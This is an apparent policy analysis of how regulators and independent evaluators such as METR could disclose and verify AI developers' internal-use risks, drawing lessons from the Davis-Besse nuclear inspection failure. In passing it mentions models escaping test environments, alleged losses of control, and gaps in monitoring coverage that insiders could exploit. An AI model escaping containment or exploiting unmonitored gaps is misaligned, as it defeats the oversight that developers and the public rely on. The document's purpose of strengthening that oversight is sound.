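With triggered publication, a figure stays confidential until it crosses a threshold, and then the regulator must release it. If the threshold were 20 incidents in a quarter, the public would learn that A had 40 and would see no figures for the others. If the threshold were public, readers could also infer that B, C, D and E each had fewer than 20. The result resembles two bands, with the exact number shown for any company in the upper one.

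This protects companies from publicity over small changes and gives journalists something worth reporting, unlike a table in which nearly every company is green. OSHA similarly issued press releases only for the larger workplace penalties.

If the first figure readers saw from company A was 40, they could not tell whether the company had suddenly become careless or had been reporting 19 incidents every quarter for two years. The regulator could solve this by also releasing A's figures for the previous two years.

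A fixed threshold is easy to understand, but developers can easily stay just below it. A threshold based on change, such as a doubling since the previous quarter, would catch a sharp rise sooner, but it would also be met if C's count went from 1 to 2. A regulator could combine the two and publish only when a count has doubled and is at least 10.

Someone also has to decide when a reporting rule applies. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report on their internal models every 90 days, or sooner if their use of those models changes significantly. They acknowledge that developers would have to watch for such changes themselves, and might rush the reports or file them improperly. Maheshwari and colleagues define the trigger more precisely. They ask each developer to maintain a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. If a new model, new permissions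 or a serious incident undermined that argument, the developer would have 14 days to send the regulator an update. Developers that noticed no change would still have to report every quarter.

Both proposals cover reports to regulators or trusted outsiders as well as any public version, and neither requires confidential figures to be released automatically. A legislature that wanted automatic release would have to write it into the law from the start, because companies might otherwise claim that the government had broken a promise of secrecy. The law should also leave officials little discretion, or they may never publish anything, as happened with drug companies' trade secrets in Oregon.

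A trigger can be dangerous when the figure it releases describes a weakness that still exists. If the law released a developer's monitoring coverage whenever it fell below 90%, a spy reading the announcement would learn that there was currently a gap. Under a deadline like Project Zero's, the regulator could learn of the drop immediately and publish it 30 days later, whether or not the developer had closed the gap. Most developers would probably close it before then.

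### Tiered disclosure

Tiered disclosure gives each audience a different amount of detail about the same events. In the example, the public might see the colour bands and a short account of each of the most serious incidents. Outside evaluators might see all the counts and longer accounts, without staff names. The regulator would see everything, including the logs.

This is the only one of the five designs that can handle explanations as well as numbers. The public could learn that A's model had left its test environment, while only the people who need to check the repair would learn how it got out. This design also lets a regulator investigate the 40 incidents without waiting for a threshold or a publication date.

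The public tier is the weak part, because a summary can easily be too vague to use. "A small number of incidents, all resolved" could describe either A's quarter or D's. The confidential tiers can also fail, because officials may lack the staff to read what they receive, as happened with the FDA's hidden reports, and because each additional recipient could leak the information.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early version of tiered release for frontier AI, called "differential disclosure". Details of how a company builds and trains its models would go only to government, while information about risks, incidents and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. A report on a dangerous incident would therefore describe what happened but not the model's design, training methods or data. Within government,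 a developer might send evidence of a dangerous capability to only some agencies.

Other developers would get this information only if they contributed their own, a condition meant to prevent free-riding. Kolt and colleagues also proposed removing company names from the versions sent to developers and experts, but not from the government's version. They acknowledged that readers might still identify a company from the tests it had run. Identification is easier with only five developers, since anyone who follows the industry could probably guess which one had reported 40 incidents.

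They left open the important question of whether reports should follow a calendar or a risk threshold. They also gave the public no tier of its own, so people would benefit indirectly, through better decisions by governments and companies. That is a lot to take on trust, given the evidence that private reports often go unread or unused.

### The proposals of 2026

More recent proposals include reporting to the public. Charnock and colleagues recommend a general public report, with sensitive details redacted, and fuller private reports for regulators and independent evaluators. They prefer separate quarterly reports to a section in the document accompanying each new model, because a developer might use its internal models for months of research that no particular release would cover.

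They also choose four items that they think would bring large benefits at little risk to companies:

- which worrying behaviours the developer watches for in its models, and how it plans to respond
- how the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones
- what safety measures cover the internal models
- what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how

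The last of these is the expert review share, one of the six candidate indicators. Charnock and colleagues take companies' commercial worries seriously, so its inclusion on their list is a good argument for publishing it. But they let developers decide what goes into the public report and what stays private until the risks are clearer. A company in A's position could report its improved monitoring publicly and its 40 incidents privately.

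Maheshwari and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, set a firmer rule based on whether a risk from internal use comes from the AI system or from people. Information about an AI system misbehaving on its own is more suitable for a public summary. Information about how a company guards against dishonest employees should go to the regulator in a separate confidential annex, because a malicious insider could use it as a guide. They compare this information to the results of penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems, because companies rarely publish those results.

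The annex would cover, for example, how many people can access a model's weights, how many can use versions without the usual safety filters, and how many employees the company has flagged as possible security risks. The public summary could cover the results of tests designed to appear unmonitored to the model, and the share of known bad behaviour that an automated monitor catches.

The rule is clear and mostly sensible, but it doesn't settle whether monitoring coverage belongs in the public report or the restricted annex. The same logs may record what an AI agent did and which employee told it to do so. An employee who wants to steal a model could exploit an unmonitored agent, so a coverage figure that looks suitable for the public is also relevant to insider threats. One solution is to publish the overall percentage and list the unmonitored systems in the annex. Readers would then have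 to rely on someone with access to the annex to tell them whether the unmonitored systems matter.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a similar split in June in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which is addressed mainly to the US federal government. Developers would describe their security programmes publicly in general terms and give a government agency detailed documentation on request. They would also tell the agency what kinds of weakness their penetration tests had found and how far repairs had progressed.

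The framework sets a stricter standard for reporting overall risk. Large developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, covering the models they sell and any substantially riskier ones they use internally. The public version should let a reader follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk to someone who had seen everything. If a regulator enforced that standard, A could not publish a reassuring summary of a bad six months. Anthropic says the reports may need to become more frequent if AI progress speeds up.

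Under the framework, developers would report critical safety incidents confidentially to the agency within 15 days, and public records laws would not apply to the reports. It therefore makes broad risk assessments public but does not require publication of the incident count, which is easier for most people to understand.

Its definition of an incident is also narrow, although it improves on California's by counting the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt. The rest follows California's definition, so most of the 80 or more losses of control that the state alleges at OpenAI would probably not reach the agency as incident reports. Rules about which events go to the public and which go only to the regulator have no effect on events that developers have no duty to report.

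Providing documents "on request" leaves a further gap, because an agency can ask about an unmonitored system only if it suspects the system exists, and a general public description is unlikely to mention it. Anthropic would have an independent evaluator read the unredacted risk reports and question the company, which gives an outsider a chance to notice such a system.

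## Who checks the figures that the public cannot see?

An unverified figure can mislead a regulator as easily as the public. Publishing a figure at least lets staff, journalists and researchers compare it with what they already know. If it is confidential, somebody else has to check it. For frontier AI, that has so far mostly been the job of independent evaluators, and the developers that give them access also negotiate what they may publish.

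### Green indicators at Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and corroded through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin lining to hold the pressure, which it was not designed to do.

The plant's public indicators had given no warning. One of them measures leakage from the cooling system, and at Davis-Besse it would have turned white above 0.5 gallons a minute. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, unexplained leakage ran at 0.1 to 0.3 gallons a minute from May 1999 until the shutdown in February 2002. It had reached 0.8 earlier, mainly because of a change to some valve piping, but that was before the NRC introduced the indicator in 2000. A lower threshold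 would not have solved the problem, because tests had shown that boric acid from leaks too small for a plant's instruments to measure directly could corrode steel by about four inches a year.

Other evidence was easier to interpret. Workers normally changed the filters on the containment's radiation monitors once a month, but from late 1998 they sometimes had to change them daily, and a laboratory found rust (iron oxide) in the filters. Workers also cleaned boric acid off the air coolers 28 times in a little over three years. Engineers found boric acid on the lid itself in 1996, 1998 and 2000.

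The NRC's resident inspectors, who work at Davis-Besse, knew most of this, but nobody connected the facts. In spring 2000 the senior resident inspector learned of the deposits on the reactor lid, expected the company to deal with them, and did not tell a supervisor. The regional office considered the plant a good performer and was concentrating on plants with worse records. INPO's confidential ratings did not reflect the problem either.

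NRC inspectors verify a reported indicator by comparing it with the plant's own records, such as control-room logs. At Davis-Besse, that comparison would probably have confirmed the leakage figure, because the task force found no fault with the number. This kind of verification catches false figures but not accurate ones that measure the wrong thing, so the NRC also relies on inspectors who look at the plant.

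Another weakness was that reviewers looked only at paperwork. The plant's quality auditors praised the cleaning of the lid in 2000 after reading a report about it, without examining the lid or the video of it. A year later an NRC team chose which problems to investigate from a list of abbreviated descriptions. The entry for the lid mentioned boric acid leakage, but not that the deposits were red-brown, a sign of corroding steel, or that there were about 15 gallons of them. The plant produced thousands of such reports a year, so the team could not have read them all in full. California's officials could miss a serious problem in the same way, because they receive summaries of internal-use risk that the developers write themselves.

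### What would an AI inspector have to check?

Suppose a developer reports no serious incidents in a quarter, and its logs contain 500 events that staff classed as minor. If 25 of those events were actually serious, an inspector who read 50 of the 500 in full, chosen at random, would have a 93% chance of finding at least one. If only five were serious, the chance would fall to 41%, and the inspector would have to read 200 to raise it to 92%. A small sample can therefore usually reveal widespread misclassification, but finding a rare, serious omission takes much more reading. Even a small sample would have improved on the practice of the US road-safety agency, which never inspected carmakers' records.

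Sampling a log can find only the events recorded in it. If a model left its test environment and nobody noticed, the log would have no record of it, so an inspector also has to test whether the developer's monitoring would detect such an event. That test requires access to the developer's own systems.

### METR's first Frontier Risk Report

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tried this kind of assessment across several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally.

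METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which non-public facts about itself METR could release, and METR used those facts in one public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments, but the companies had no right to approve or veto the report. This gave METR more independence than it had in some of its earlier evaluations, which it had to submit to companies for approval.

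A company could leave the project silently at any time before approving its facts for release. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew, perhaps because it disliked what it read in private. METR noted a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it calls subjective. Companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

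METR says it let companies exit silently and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because it needs good working relations with them. It also acknowledges sometimes leaving out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and trying not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. METR stands by its conclusions, but it says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and it wants clearer standards for future assessments.

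The lack of comparisons probably matters most to the public. A report that avoids comparing the four companies puts much less pressure on the worst one than the Wisconsin hospital report put on the worst hospitals. Leaving comparisons out was still a reasonable compromise for a first attempt, because the companies could have refused, and the public would then have learned nothing.

### More access, more redactions

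Within months METR was working under several sets of terms. In July and August 2026 it investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI with Redwood Research. In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a single document. That month Anthropic also gave six METR staff access comparable to an employee's, and it cannot veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). It can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research.

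| METR's assessment | What METR could examine | What the company could remove | What readers learned about removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, early 2026 | Internal models and non-public information | Any non-public fact about itself | Only those METR thought highly relevant |
| OpenAI incident, August 2026 | Evidence from six days on site, but not the model involved | Any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work | How much the removals mattered |
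| Anthropic's misalignment risk, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Any part of the review, or all of it | That there were none |
| AI acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | A private Risk Report and extensive other data | Any non-public information | That they covered most of the best evidence, with a table of what was missing |

The review with the strictest terms was published without redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The assessment with the deepest access was published without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An evaluator who reads only one document has little confidential information to reveal, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of an evaluator's freedom. Readers need to know what the evaluator saw as well as what the company removed.

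Anthropic told METR that the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, since publishing such figures could speed up a race. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted evidence, but readers still have to take those conclusions largely on METR's word.

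An outside reader with access to the private figures can still add useful detail to the public account. Anthropic's public Risk Report for August 2026 stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and judged it more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

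The public sentence was accurate, and its number would have passed a check against company records, but METR objected to the impression it gave. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A developer that judges for itself whether it has crossed a threshold has an obvious reason to conclude that it hasn't. An evaluator who has read the private version and can disagree in public is a useful check on that judgment.

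### Four levels of public reporting

The options for an embedded evaluator range from silence to a full account. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, distinguish four levels:

- **Nothing.** The evaluator reports privately to the developer, and the public does not learn that an assessment took place.
- **A statement.** The public learns who assessed which developer, why and when, but not what they found.
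- **A summary.** The evaluator publishes the scope, the access received, the main findings and the recommendations, without the detailed evidence.
- **A detailed report.** The evaluator also publishes the methods, the evidence and reasoning behind each finding, and the questions that remain open.

Developers are most willing to take part when nothing is published, since this exposes neither their weaknesses nor their secrets, but they then face no public pressure to fix anything. A public statement could be worse in one respect, because readers may assume that a developer passed simply because it was assessed. The quality audit at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant gave the plant's own managers this kind of false comfort.

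A summary takes less work to prepare and to clear for release. It could include a standard rating, which would let readers compare developers if the assessments were similar enough. But the developer and the evaluator may disagree about what belongs in a summary, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer could press an evaluator to leave out a near miss because it caused no harm.

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. They argue that readers need the evidence to tell a well-supported conclusion from a tentative one, and that internal models and safeguards change too fast for a yearly review. Quarterly reporting would also match the default schedule for the internal-use summaries that California's larger developers file. The developer would publish a response to each report, giving the recommendations it accepts, a timetable, and its reasons for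 rejecting the rest, and would later publish updates on its progress.

Detailed reports take longer to write, reveal more that attackers or rivals could use, and give the evaluator and the company more to argue over before publication. METR published its report on the four companies about two months after the assessment period ended, and a similar delay would leave little time in a quarterly cycle. Evaluators who stay inside the company could probably work faster, since they would not have to negotiate access and learn the systems again each time.

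Some agreements might also include an exit clause letting the developer block the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. The public would then learn only those facts whenever the findings were bad. Charnock and colleagues mention the clause as a way to attract reluctant developers, but they recommend that developers not be able to block publication. A regulator that relied on such reports would have good reason to insist on the same.

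### Can a company redact bad news?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who would report incidents and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. He concedes that however long Anthropic's own risk reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

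Amodei also proposed that developers be allowed to redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues adopt a similar rule and add that the evaluator should keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

The weak point in this rule is the exception for "commercially sensitive" information, because bad safety news can drive away a company's customers. A federal appeals court once treated INPO's reports as commercial partly for that reason. Such a broad reading of the exception would defeat the rule's purpose. A narrower reading would use the trade-secret test, so that an incident count stayed in the report while details of a training method could be removed.

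Somebody also has to settle disputes over redactions. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing unresolved disagreements alongside the findings, but this would not show readers who was right. A regulator could read the disputed passage and rule on it, much as it could on a trade-secret claim. Evaluators would then not have to choose between accepting a doubtful redaction and risking their access.

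The rules for embedded evaluators are still voluntary. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes embedded evaluators as one of five elements of AI legislation. Until a law requires them, a developer can presumably end the arrangement if it dislikes the results.

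### Do regulators have the staff?

Regulators in other industries put people on site. The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and US bank supervisors keep a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, as Charnock and colleagues note. No AI regulator has comparable inspectors inside a developer.

A small staff could read the six candidate indicators, but checking them is harder. METR and Redwood had so much material to review at OpenAI that they delegated substantial analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A state official with full legal access would face the same logs and would probably have less experience of how such systems work.

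Singer, Ziosi and colleagues point out that AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and that California will need to strengthen the organisations that can test the companies' claims. It is unclear how many officials will read developers' filings.

Besides enough staff, an AI regulator would need a list of checks that they must carry out, at intervals short enough for a field in which a model may spend only a few months in internal use. Davis-Besse had resident inspectors, and the NRC had a written procedure for checking how plants control boric acid corrosion. But the procedure was optional, and inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years. The NRC cancelled it for lack of use in September 2001, six months before workers found the hole. About two and a half years also passed between two NRC inspections of how the plant dealt with its own problems.

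Regulators could use private evaluators. Illinois will require annual audits, and companies have promised to use outside auditors under the White House Accord. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. That money would do much to solve the staffing problem, but part of it comes from Anthropic, which is itself under evaluation.

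### Capture, auditors and whistleblowers

A regulator or evaluator is captured when it comes to serve the interests of the company it is supposed to check, which can happen without bribery. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's regional staff accepted plausible explanations for the leakage, partly because they already thought well of the plant. The NRC wanted all vulnerable reactors inspected by the end of 2001 and prepared an order to shut Davis-Besse down, but then accepted the operator's case for running until mid-February.

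Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that it has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges thinks accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

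The point about authority is hard to answer. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is too generous, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. The point about independence is less clear-cut. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the early warning threshold, which a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to do. METR also thanked donors in its *Progress Report* (2026) for supporting its hiring, so it does not depend on fees from the companies as commercial auditors do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out similar conditions, including that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

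Accenture is a harder case, since it earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators should avoid significant commercial ties to the developers they assess and never receive payments that depend on the outcome. They also suggest rotating evaluators between assessments and imposing a waiting period before anyone joins a developer they have assessed, or one of its rivals. Nuclear regulation, bank supervision and auditing have such rules. In AI these rules would be disruptive, because few people have the expertise and each departing evaluator would take knowledge of the developer's systems with them. Having colleagues who are not embedded review the findings would be a less disruptive safeguard.

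Legislatures can have auditors check the regulators. After Davis-Besse, the NRC's task force made 51 recommendations to the agency, and its senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2004) then published a table of the NRC's progress on them, with the agency's comments and GAO's replies. An auditor with the same powers over an AI regulator could read the confidential filings, test whether officials had acted on them, and publish the answer without releasing any company's figures. California's yearly report to its Legislature will not provide this independent check, because the office that receives the incident reports will write it. Legislators would do well to commission such an audit early, since GAO's came only after the hole had formed in the reactor's lid.

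Whistleblowers can reveal what a formal check misses if their complaints reach someone outside the chain of command. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, a concern about how thoroughly workers had cleaned the reactor lid in 2000 apparently never entered the company's system for employee concerns, although the NRC's task force thought it belonged there. An employee at an AI developer may be the only person who knows that a reported monitoring figure leaves out an important system.

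Embedded evaluators may find themselves in the same position, bound by confidentiality agreements and aware of a problem that the developer refuses to fix. A law that protects only a developer's employees might not cover them. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to report serious risks to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own organisation. They also propose a formal route for unresolved concerns, from a senior safety employee to the board and, in exceptional cases, to a government body. The public report on METR's first embedded pilot at Anthropic describes no such route. Anthropic fixed one serious flaw within a day of hearing about it, so that case does not show what would have happened if it had refused.
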